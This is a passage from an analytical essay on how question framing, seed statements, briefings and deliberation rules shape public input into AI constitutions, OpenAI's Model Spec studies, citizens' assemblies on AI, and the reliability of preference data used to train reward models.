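A few of the final principles concern catastrophic risk. One is to choose whichever of two replies is less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate it. The researchers formed it by merging a seed statement with a participant's statement that AI should not wish to eradicate humans. Another, formed from three participant statements, is that AI should not control, rule or lead humans. So some people raised loss of control even when asked about a chatbot, though a seed statement may have brought it to mind. Because the researchers merged similar statements,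 the number of principles on a subject is a poor measure of how many people raised it.

### Why rules for conduct leave out society-wide risks

The principles in these constitutions help a model choose between two replies. This works well for harms a single reply can cause, such as an insult, a false medical claim or instructions for a scam. It also works for some catastrophic risks, because a chatbot can refuse to help someone make a biological weapon.

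Asking people for rules that a chatbot should follow doesn't work for dangers that arise from many systems and decisions together. Suppose a man fears that companies will race to build AI that nobody can control. He may want treaties, inspections or slower development, but none of these is a rule for a chatbot's reply. The closest he can come is a rule that AI should not threaten humanity. Many people who have never worried about a race would agree with that rule, so his support for it wouldn't reveal his specific concern.

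The same applies to some everyday harms. A woman who fears mass unemployment can't object to any particular reply, since the harm comes from thousands of employers deciding they need fewer staff, not from helping one manager write a report. In the exercise with OpenAI, she could have voted for statements about jobs, and the man for statements about arms races between companies.

But the narrow question doesn't fully explain why so few of the public's principles were about catastrophe. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) also includes the company's own 58 principles, which cover the same kind of conduct. The last 15 are mostly about threats to humanity, power-seeking, selfishness and an AI's sense of its own identity. Three of them explicitly mention a threat or risk to humanity, compared with one of the public's 75. People who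 know the subject can evidently fit more of these concerns into rules for a chatbot than most of the public thought to.

The two exercises are harder to compare because they used different voting systems. In a Polis vote, people can agree with every rule, so a rule about a catastrophic risk can win approval even if that risk is nobody's main concern. A pairwise vote shows how it compares with the alternatives.

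### Asking about a world without the application

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 people in the United States what would happen if nobody built the technology, a question that neither exercise above included. This academic survey described an AI system like today's chatbots and a more powerful one that might exist in five to ten years. Participants listed tasks that these systems could help with or take over, and picked the one that AI would change most.

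Participants then described, in their own words, the benefits of this application, the harm it could do if people misused it and the harm it could do if it worked badly. They then imagined that it was banned or never developed, and described the harms and benefits of that outcome. Finally, they said whether it should be developed. The organisers provided no seed statements, and participants didn't vote on each other's answers.

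| Harm that people named | From misuse or unintended consequences | From poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social or psychological harm | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Economic harm | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Physical effects | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| No harm | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The same people answered both questions about the same application, so these differences can't be due to different samples. But people may have answered differently because the questions describe different dangers. Some may also have left extinction out of the second answer because they had just mentioned it. The extinction figures are also small, representing 17 and 6 people.

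The design probably discouraged talk of catastrophe in another way. Participants chose one application, most often in areas such as medicine, education or research, and answered questions about how it would affect individuals. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI may see no reason to mention that when describing the risks of a meal-planning program. Participants had also started by thinking about useful tasks, which is close to an opportunity framing.

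People raised different considerations when asked about not developing an application. On the harms, 32.9% said that its absence would limit human potential, for instance by wasting people's time, while 16.6% saw no harm. On the benefits, 43.4% mentioned human growth, including less dependence on technology, and 17.6% mentioned job security. Concerns about overreliance and unemployment therefore came up as reasons not to build something, whereas an exercise that takes development for granted can record them only as problems to manage.

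In the end, 83% said their chosen application should be developed. Their ratings of the harm of not developing it predicted this judgement better than their ratings of the harms or benefits of developing it. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about the alternative gives a deeper understanding of people's views. That may be true, but people who already wanted an application would naturally see more harm in not developing it. Everyone answered the questions about not developing it, so the survey can't show whether those questions changed anyone's mind.

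### OpenAI's Model Spec

In its later exercises, OpenAI asked people to judge examples. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States.

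Participants ranked four possible replies to each of between 5 and 20 invented requests from chatbot users, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI selected requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and AI models wrote the replies. Much like seed statements, these requests and replies determined what people were comparing. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

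The company then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure covers only the replies that people ranked, so it isn't evidence that they approve of the whole document, let alone of how OpenAI handles the risks of AI.

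After the public had given its input, OpenAI's staff reviewed proposed changes to the Model Spec, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. They considered dangers that a single conversation doesn't reveal, such as the mass manipulation that a more permissive rule could allow. OpenAI says that participants had judged individual replies without necessarily thinking about such wider effects. In this exercise, the company's reviewers had to raise the society-wide risks themselves.

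In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants had used to judge chatbot replies to a set of requests. The requests were based on 12 principles from the Model Spec, including fairness, empathy, admitting uncertainty and avoiding erotica. All 12 concern a chatbot's conduct, and the one closest to a society-wide risk forbids helping with targeted political manipulation.

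For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could write others. Nobody else saw the criteria they wrote, so a new idea couldn't gain support as it could on All Our Ideas. Language models then filtered out criteria that were unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or too subjective to apply. About 15,000 remained, covering 986 requests.

One method of scoring replies gave more weight to criteria that more people had rated, by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counted twice as much as one with the same average that only its author had rated. This sensibly limits the effect of one person's odd opinion, but it favours the organisers' criteria over the participants' own.

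Hitzig and colleagues also had 982 people, most of them from the original study, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. So the criteria reflected some of what people want from a reply, but because the test used the same requests, it couldn't reveal concerns those requests had left out.

OpenAI has kept this approach, and in March 2026 its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI. Yet participants had little chance to say what they feared from AI, even when a request concerned economic policy. One invented user asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Someone worried about losing work to AI might have had plenty to say about that, but participants were judging how a chatbot should answer. Their main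 criteria were that the chatbot should cite evidence from real trials, give both sides, discuss incentives to work and avoid implying that poorer people are lazy.

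## Does deliberation correct the framing or build it in?

Deliberation can cancel out a framing when participants arrive with different ones. It is much less able to correct a framing that the organisers gave everyone, because no participant starts with an alternative. Most mini-publics contain both kinds of framing, since members bring their own ideas about AI from the news and from work, but all answer the same question using the same briefing.

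### How organisers frame a mini-public

The organisers of a citizens' assembly start to frame its discussion when they choose the question. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for institutions that want to run these assemblies, lists choosing and defining the issue among the organisers' tasks. An assembly asked how hospitals should use AI will discuss wrong diagnoses and patient records. Some members may also fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, but they have no obvious reason to mention it when the question is about hospitals.

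Briefing materials can have more influence in a mini-public than in a poll, because members may spend whole days with them. If members know little about the subject beforehand, the briefing supplies many of the considerations they weigh.

The choice of experts determines which topics members can explore in depth. In a British exercise on climate change in 2012, the organisers recruited 12 specialists, but only a volcanologist and a manager from a conservation charity came to the workshop where citizens could question them. The lead researcher summarised the views of the other ten. Similarly, an AI assembly that hears from a labour economist and an employment lawyer will learn more about job losses than about losing control of AI, however fair the speakers are.

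Facilitators choose which remarks to follow up and which to treat as off the subject. An AI system did part of this work at a 2024 assembly on online fraud in Taiwan. According to Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, it showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and cut interruptions off after five seconds. Any summary has to leave something out, and in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore warns that AI models are not neutral when they summarise public input. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models tended to narrow the world's range of moral views. An AI summary could similarly leave out an unusual worry.

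The form of the final recommendations is also part of the framing. DemocracyNext says that members of a citizens' assembly look for common ground and make collective recommendations, so a worry that divides them, or that they have no remedy for, may be left out of the final report. Taiwan's assembly had a strict requirement for common ground. Members sat at virtual tables of ten, and each table could put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with. Tang said that this kept the most drastic proposals from being put forward.

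Such a rule lets a single opponent block a proposal, so even a popular one can fail at most tables. Suppose that 80% of the public could live with a ban on training more powerful AI systems. The chance that a randomly formed table of ten includes no opponent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Unless the discussion changed people's minds, only about five of Taiwan's 44 tables would put the ban forward. If tables decided by majority vote instead, the ban would win at about 97% of them. A reader of the final report could conclude that the public rejected a ban in the first case and demanded one in the second, although people's opinions were the same in both.

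A consent rule prevents a majority from ignoring the participants who would suffer most. But it also favours moderate remedies, and people are most likely to propose drastic remedies for catastrophic risks.

Bellamy (2017), in *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance*, varied the rules of discussion across three workshops on geoengineering experiments, using majoritarian, consensual and individualistic deliberation. Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming. The study concluded that people's acceptance of the experiments depended mainly on how controllable the experiments seemed. Some concerns may be strong enough to come up under any rule, although three workshops are too few to separate the effect of the rules from differences between the participants.

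### When discussion weakens a framing

The classic experiment on conversation and framing is Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Some participants read an article that treated a proposal to reform American campaign finance as a question of free speech, which is a reason to oppose spending limits. Others read an article on the same proposal that focused on the influence of special interests, which is a reason to support the limits.

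Some participants then gave their opinions without talking to anyone. The rest first discussed the issue in groups of four. In some groups, everyone had read the same article, while in others two people had read each version.

The two articles produced different levels of support among people who had no discussion. This gap was unchanged among people who talked with others who had read the same article, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both articles. Druckman and Nelson contacted participants again about ten days later and found that the articles' effects had been short-lived.

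The mixed groups are good evidence that ordinary conversation can undo a framing without experts or trained facilitators. But a mini-public in which everyone has read the same briefing is more like the unmixed groups. If that briefing covers only extinction, or only jobs, members can't learn about other risks from each other's reading. They can still draw on what they already knew, which may be enough on a familiar subject such as taxes. On AI, whether it is enough depends on who is in the group.

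In Anthropic's interviews with users of its chatbot, 7% of people raised existential risk and 5% raised bias. If the same shares applied to a randomly formed table of ten, there would be a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) that nobody brought up existential risk and a 60% chance that nobody brought up bias. Both chances are probably lower at a long event, since people may voice more worries over a weekend than in one interview. In an assembly of 100 people, somebody would almost certainly raise each. Whether a mini-public mixes its framings therefore depends partly on whether people hear what other tables discussed.

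In a 2014 book chapter, Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren made the general case that a well-designed mini-public can overcome the damage framing can do to deliberation. They say this damage occurs because people who see an issue in only one way have little reason to consider other people's arguments. In their view, organisers can bring together people who see the issue differently, and can frame it for deliberation by setting out several approaches and helping people weigh them. This differs from framing for persuasion, which promotes one view and settles in advance which conclusion people should reach.

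An AI briefing written for deliberation might describe three approaches and the drawbacks of each: one puts economic growth first, another fairness, and the third preventing catastrophe. This would resemble Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups, except that the variety would come from the briefing. The organisers would still have to choose which approaches to include, and a briefing with three looks balanced even if it omits a fourth that many people would have chosen, such as not building the technology at all.

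Research on deliberative polls gives some support to the idea that discussion corrects earlier influences. In these polls, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. *Deliberative Distortions* examines whether small-group discussion makes people more alike, more extreme or subject to domination by a few members. It found that any such distortions depended on how organisers designed the event, and it stresses that discussion can undo outside influences on people's attitudes.

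Deliberative polls can also bring opinions closer together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) analysed four large American polls on subjects that included climate policy, voting reform and chatbots, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. This could have happened because people cancelled out each other's partisan framings, or because everyone read the same materials and moved towards the view those materials favoured. Comparing opinions before and after the event can't distinguish between these explanations.

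### Geoengineering: a good discussion of a narrow question

The British debate on geoengineering shows how a group can reason well about a question it would not have chosen. In 2009 a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, divided geoengineering into two types, removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The report also called for public dialogue. The first large dialogue, *Experiment Earth?*, ran from February to May 2010, and its sponsors included public research funders. It centred on three workshops of about 30 people, each lasting two full days.

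Facilitators gave participants nine geoengineering options, each with a short list of risks and benefits. Most participants knew little about the subject at first but were keen to discuss it. They preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight, and they wanted geoengineering to support emissions cuts, not replace them. An official evaluation concluded that the exercise had met its sponsors' objectives and that participants had found their exchanges with scientists extremely valuable.

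*Crafting a public for geoengineering* (Bellamy and Lezaun, 2015) recounts later reviewers' objections. Facilitators had often asked participants to imagine a climate emergency, which favoured options that would work quickly and, according to one review, "artificially enhanced the acceptability of conducting research". They had also introduced biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil, as a natural process, and compared machines that capture carbon dioxide to artificial trees. The exercise's reported finding was that the public preferred natural options. Because the discussion centred on the risks and benefits of individual technologies, participants had little chance to compare geoengineering with other responses to climate change.

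Two years later, in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014) asked 13 people from Norfolk a wider question: how should society respond to climate change? Before seeing any options, participants discussed global environmental problems in two groups, one of men and one of women. Both groups suggested renewable energy and individual action. Neither explicitly mentioned geoengineering, although the women suggested planting forests on a large scale, which some people count as geoengineering.

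The researchers then introduced seven main options. Three were forms of geoengineering, and the others included offshore wind, carbon trading and carrying on as usual. Participants could add options and developed their own criteria for scoring the options. Options that cut emissions did better than geoengineering.

| | *Experiment Earth?* (2010) | Norfolk panel (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What do people think of geoengineering? | How should society respond to climate change? |
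| Options | Nine forms of geoengineering | Three forms of geoengineering and four other main options, plus optional additions |
| Main preference | Removing carbon dioxide over reflecting sunlight | Cutting emissions over geoengineering |
| How biochar appeared | Organisers described it as natural | Participants saw it as unnatural |

These preferences do not contradict each other. Participants in 2010 may also have preferred cutting emissions to every form of geoengineering, but a ranking of nine geoengineering options could not show that. The disagreement about biochar is more direct evidence of framing. The Norfolk researchers deliberately avoided mentioning naturalness, but participants brought it up anyway. They thought biochar was unnatural because people have to manufacture it, and that carbon-capture machines were natural because the carbon goes back into the ground.

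The comparison has weaknesses. The Norfolk panel had only 13 members, who had answered a recruitment survey about environmental challenges, and nobody randomly assigned people to the two questions. The specialists in the Norfolk exercise also ranked emission cuts above geoengineering, which suggests that the result was not peculiar to the panel. But they scored the same main options, so their agreement does not show that the researchers had chosen the right ones.

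*Deliberative mapping of options for tackling climate change*, a summary in the UK Energy Research Centre's database, credits the Norfolk exercise's diverse results to letting participants frame the issue themselves. That is only partly true. The researchers widened a narrow framing, but they still chose the subject of climate change and wrote the seven main options.

Some people in the geoengineering debate had a fear similar to the distraction hypothesis, that discussing geoengineering would weaken people's resolve to cut emissions. *Experiment Earth?* found no sign of this, much as Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of distraction in their main experiments. But participants who cared strongly about cutting emissions still spent most of the 2010 discussions on geoengineering. An AI assembly could likewise spend a weekend on a risk that few of its members consider the most important.

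### What AI mini-publics have discussed

The table compares two completed AI exercises with two that were still being planned in September 2026. The last column shows which of the three classes of risk appear in the results or, for the planned exercises, which the subject seems likely to bring out.

| Exercise | Subject | Organiser or sponsor | Starting material | Classes of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
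| Community Forum on chatbots, 2023 (393 participants in the US) | How chatbots should behave | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | Balanced briefing and a fixed list of proposals | Mainly everyday harm |
| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2024 (447 participants) | What to do about AI-made scam advertisements and deepfakes | Taiwan's digital ministry | A text message asking the public for ideas | Misuse |
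| Proposed assembly on frontier AI, 2026 | How fast the most powerful AI should advance | Independent of AI companies and national governments | No results yet | Probably catastrophic risk |
| Community assemblies of the Citizens' Track on AI, 2026 | What communities think about AI | A coalition of civil-society groups | A shared toolkit, still in development | Could be any of the three |

In every row, the risks in the last column follow closely from the subject, so the two completed exercises give little evidence of which risks their participants would have put first.

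Meta's forum was a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues list 34 of its proposals under six topics, including how human-like chatbots should be, which sources they should use and how far they should adapt to each user. These topics can bring out everyday harms such as false information or emotional dependence. None of them is about criminals or losing control of AI. A participant could have mentioned either in discussion, but the before-and-after questions would not have recorded it unless a proposal covered it.

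Hewitt and colleagues then used these proposals, and 31 on other political subjects, to test AI models. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, either about one of the political topics or, in the control group, about travel. On the chatbot proposals, people's views tended to move in the same direction as those of participants in Meta's forum, but the control group's views showed no such pattern. The researchers conclude that discussing the issues, rather than merely using a chatbot, changed people's minds.

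This agreement between two methods is some evidence that, on the 34 proposals, Meta's participants reached the answers people give when they are well informed. However, everyone in both studies considered the same list, so the agreement provides no information about concerns that the list left out.

Taiwan's assembly began with a more open question. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what people should do together, then chose 447 people who matched the population. People could propose any remedy, but the problem was already set. Tang said the aim was to respond to fraudulent advertisements and deepfakes without top-down censorship. The assembly's focus on misuse is therefore not evidence that people in Taiwan worry about fraud more than unemployment or extinction.

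According to Tang, Taiwan now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, and the organisers of each one consult people harmed by that kind of AI system. This brings in first-hand knowledge that a random sample might lack. But someone has to choose the categories, and separate assemblies cannot show how people would rank them. Consulting victims also suits some risks better than others. A woman who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam can describe what happened, but nobody has yet experienced the loss of control over a superhuman AI system.

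The occasion for a deliberation can also narrow the risks people raise. The report of an earlier alignment assembly was produced in connection with the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting of governments. According to Tang, the report found that people universally recognised deepfakes and false information around elections as short-term risks. People may well have named these risks at any event, but a summit about democracy is a strong reminder of elections, and "short-term" leaves out many catastrophic risks.

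A proper test would randomly assign people from one pool to groups with different framings and keep everything else the same. Some groups might receive a briefing on extinction and others a briefing on fairness or jobs, and researchers would then compare their recommendations. No published study seems to have done this for AI. People deliberating at the same table influence each other, so researchers would need many tables, which would make the study expensive.

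### An assembly on the pace of AI

A recent proposal shows how much a sponsor can decide, through its choice of question, before an assembly meets. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Eleven days later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and her co-author Tang (2026) argued for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

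The essay compares the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would likewise all be better off if they slowed down together, but each fears that its rivals will race ahead, so they need a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom everyone believes.

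As with the polls on slowing down, a vote for a slower pace would not show which risk the members had in mind. Some members might also have no simple answer to a question about pace. One might think the real problem is which companies own AI, and another might want faster progress in medicine but slower progress in chatbots for children.

Including the stag hunt in the briefing would add another framing. Its premise is that everyone prefers a shared slowdown and only needs to be able to trust the others. But a member who believes that delay would cause deaths by postponing new treatments might prefer rapid progress even if every company and country could be trusted to slow down. A briefing built on the stag hunt would treat the question of whether to slow down as settled, even though members may disagree about it.

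In the United States, at least, the question would match a widespread concern. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. However, the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown, and the president said "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly sponsored by his government might ask how America could keep its lead safely. The same members would then probably spend more time on competition with China and misuse by foreign powers, and less on whether anyone should build such systems.

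Landemore had proposed different questions a month earlier, in August. She wanted to ask people around the world what they would like AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. She called "doomism and competitiveness anxiety" terrible organising principles and wanted a positive story about what AI is for. A question about what AI should never do prompts people to suggest prohibitions, such as a ban on AI that chooses whom to kill, while a question about pace prompts them to judge what speed is right. Both questions are reasonable, but a sponsor who asked only one would learn little about how people would answer the other.

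The August plan would begin by consulting people through widely used chatbots to produce a draft text within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions with each other. Eventually, assemblies in many countries would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace it. Like seed statements in online voting, the draft could influence later participants even if they were free to change every line.

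Other writers would give assemblies more specific tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, suggests that an assembly could set limits before an emergency on what officials may do during one. Meeting early might avoid some of the pressure that the imagined emergency created in *Experiment Earth?*. But the members would still need some emergency in mind. They might allow officials to do far more if the briefing described an AI system that nobody could switch off than if it described a wave of automated fraud.

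The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to the international governance of AI. It is working from the local level upwards, and in September 2026 it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Local organisers could use it to discuss a new data centre in one town and AI tutors in another. If the toolkit also supplies the questions and background reading, results from different places will be easier to compare, but every assembly that relies on it will start with the same omissions.

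## How much does framing sensitivity weaken public values as a target for AI training?

Framing sensitivity weakens public input most when a developer uses that input to rank risks or settle close trade-offs. It matters much less for broad rules of conduct, such as being truthful, that large majorities support under almost any wording. Public input also passes through several steps before it affects a model, and each step can shrink a framing effect, enlarge it or add a new one.

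### From an answer to a model's behaviour

Public input can reach a model by two main routes. On the written route, organisers turn popular statements into a constitution of principles, and developers train a model to follow it. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), this training has two stages. In supervised learning, the model learns from replies that an AI system has revised to fit the principles. In reinforcement learning, an AI system uses the principles to judge new replies, and the model learns from those judgements.

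In the feedback route, which doesn't need written principles, people compare or score a chatbot's replies. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge other replies. The chatbot then learns to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

Both routes combine many people's answers, which removes some errors but not others. Suppose that 55% of people usually prefer option A to option B, but each person has a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer on a particular day. Option A gets about 54% of the vote and still wins. Suppose instead that the wording makes 14% of A's supporters switch to B and has no effect on B's supporters. Option A gets about 47% and loses. A bigger sample would not help, because the wording shifts answers only from A to B.

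When a cutoff decides which statements are included, a framing effect can make no difference to the result or a larger one than its size suggests. In Anthropic's exercise, the two groups' levels of agreement, multiplied together, had to reach about 0.723. A statement with 95% support in both groups scores 0.90. If a less favourable question lowered its support by five points in each group, it would still score 0.81, well above the cutoff. A statement with 86% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.73, and a drop of one point in each group would exclude it.

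The wording of guidelines can change again after the public has voted on them. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite 185 guidelines, some of them from Anthropic's exercise, as instructions for choosing between two replies. They compared the replies a model chose under each instruction with the ones people preferred. Positive instructions, such as choosing the most reliable reply, matched people's preferences better than negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable reply. After training, however, models followed negative instructions better. Two constitutions that mean the same to voters could therefore produce different models.

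Training can also make differences between constitutions harder to see. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained models on two constitutions and found little difference in their scores on standard tests of reasoning and bias. But one model's replies emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination much more than the other's. A developer who looked only at the test scores could conclude that the choice of constitution hardly mattered, even though users were getting noticeably different advice.

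*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how much wrong human feedback a reward model can absorb. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in part of an existing set of human judgements. The margin by which the reward model favoured better replies halved when about 16% of the judgements were swapped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on the standard test was a poor early sign of this decline, since swapping 10% of the judgements lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

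With 30% of the judgements swapped, the small model reversed 40% of its preferences when the errors were in the closest calls, but only 23% when they were in the clearest cases. If framing mainly moves people who are torn, as Zaller and Feldman's account implies, it will mostly affect close calls. Real framing effects also push answers in a particular direction, which Wu's swaps were not designed to imitate. A question that makes people think of danger could teach a reward model to prefer cautious replies, as well as making it less certain.

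### Rules for conduct and priorities among risks

Developers can use public input to decide how a model should behave or which risks deserve the most attention. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list several points at which the public could have a say. The earliest is the decision whether to build a system for a particular purpose at all. Later ones include choosing the data, labelling it and setting the training objectives.

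A list of the risks people mention matters more for setting priorities than for deciding how an AI should behave. If reading about extinction makes more people mention it, a chatbot has no reason to change how it helps a student with an essay, but a company that divides its safety budget in proportion to mentions would have to change its spending. In the earlier example of a person with ten worries, catastrophic risks rose from 10% of all mentions before the opening passage to 31% after it. The company would therefore roughly triple its budget for catastrophic risks, although the invented person was no more worried about any of the original ten.

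Knowing which risks people raise doesn't tell developers what rule to write, either. Two people might both fear misinformation, but one might want a chatbot to refuse political questions while the other wants it to answer them with sources. To write a rule, developers need to know what people would want done about the risk and what they would give up to have that done.

How often people mention a risk is a poor basis for setting priorities in any case. How much to spend on a risk depends partly on facts, such as how likely it is and whether the money would reduce it. It also depends on values, such as whether avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss matters more than preventing a smaller harm that is almost certain. The public has a strong claim to be heard on values, but someone who says "jobs" when asked about AI has not said how they would weigh one risk against another.

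Framing can still affect rules for conduct. The best-developed sceptical argument is about how people judge what a chatbot says and what users ask it to do.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether people's answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four types that each need different treatment.

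| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference put together on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the participants |
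| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell the types apart. A person's answers should stay similar when a question is repeated later, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with its options in a different order. Their answers to different questions about the same value should also be similar. Passing all four tests doesn't prove that an answer means what the developer thinks. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean kind, and both would look consistent.

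Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' replies. In 136 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The replies were identical in 65 of these pairs, so the gaps in the other 71 could be reasonable reactions to different replies. The researchers then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the model was also the same, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case classified as a non-attitude, a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

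The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do. The classification also relied on judgement. The researchers treated the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a plausible preference that would explain such different scores.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. To test framing, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent.

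| Subject of the request | Average harm rating, wording A | Average harm rating, wording B | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 | 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 80 | 65 | 24% |

For the app requests, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings substantially, but the average hardly moved because their changes cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the changes tended to go the same way, and the average fell by 15 points. But one version was worded as ignoring alarms and the other as maximising power, so some people may have thought that they described different dangers. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more typical.

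### What the headline figures measure

The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. These figures come from a different measure of inconsistency, which involved no rewording. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.

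The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

For the other figure, the researchers simulated small panels of the kind developers often use, drawing five raters at a time and taking the majority view. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, excluding the less consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Excluding the more consistent half reversed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 out of 150 is just under 18.7%.

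Careful judgement can look like inconsistency under this measure. Suppose a father thinks any request about personal data is dangerous and rates them all at about 90. A teacher rates a question about how schools store grades at 20 and a request for a pupil's home address at 95. Neither ever changes their mind. The father looks highly consistent, while the teacher may look little better than random, because the teacher's ratings vary widely within the theme. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of every degree of harm, so a careful rater had plenty of variation to respond to. This flaw in the measure could also help explain why the people classed as consistent gave higher ratings.

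The requests were also unusually difficult. Li and colleagues looked for requests that divide people, and aimed for 64% of them to fall in the middle of the range from harmless to harmful. A small change in who rates such requests can easily reverse the majority, and the effect would probably be smaller with more ordinary requests.

Even with these weaknesses, the result matters for developers because it shows that deciding whose answers are reliable can also mean making a decision about values. Excluding the less consistent raters would produce a stricter AI system, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would be a better one. Developers could not easily avoid the choice by recruiting different people, since age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

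The researchers extend their argument to constitutions. They suggest that people might react differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", so different procedures would produce different constitutions. They argue this by analogy and did not test it. The two sentences also differ slightly in meaning, because an AI system could avoid deceiving its users while lying to everyone else. The experiments by Kyrychenko and colleagues don't test the suggestion either, because they examined how an AI model applies principles, not whether people endorse them.

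### Moral choices on different days

People's moral choices can change even when the wording stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw the same six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, mixed in with many other pairs. Only the order of the patients and of their details changed. Researchers have proposed using such surveys to teach AI systems how to allocate organs.

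The larger of two studies analyzed answers from 52 people on three easy pairs and three controversial ones. People departed from their own usual choice no more than 1% of the time on the easy pairs, but 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

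Boerstler and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. People may be more consistent than the 80% suggests, because the models were imperfect. Even when the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models of the same simulated person from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

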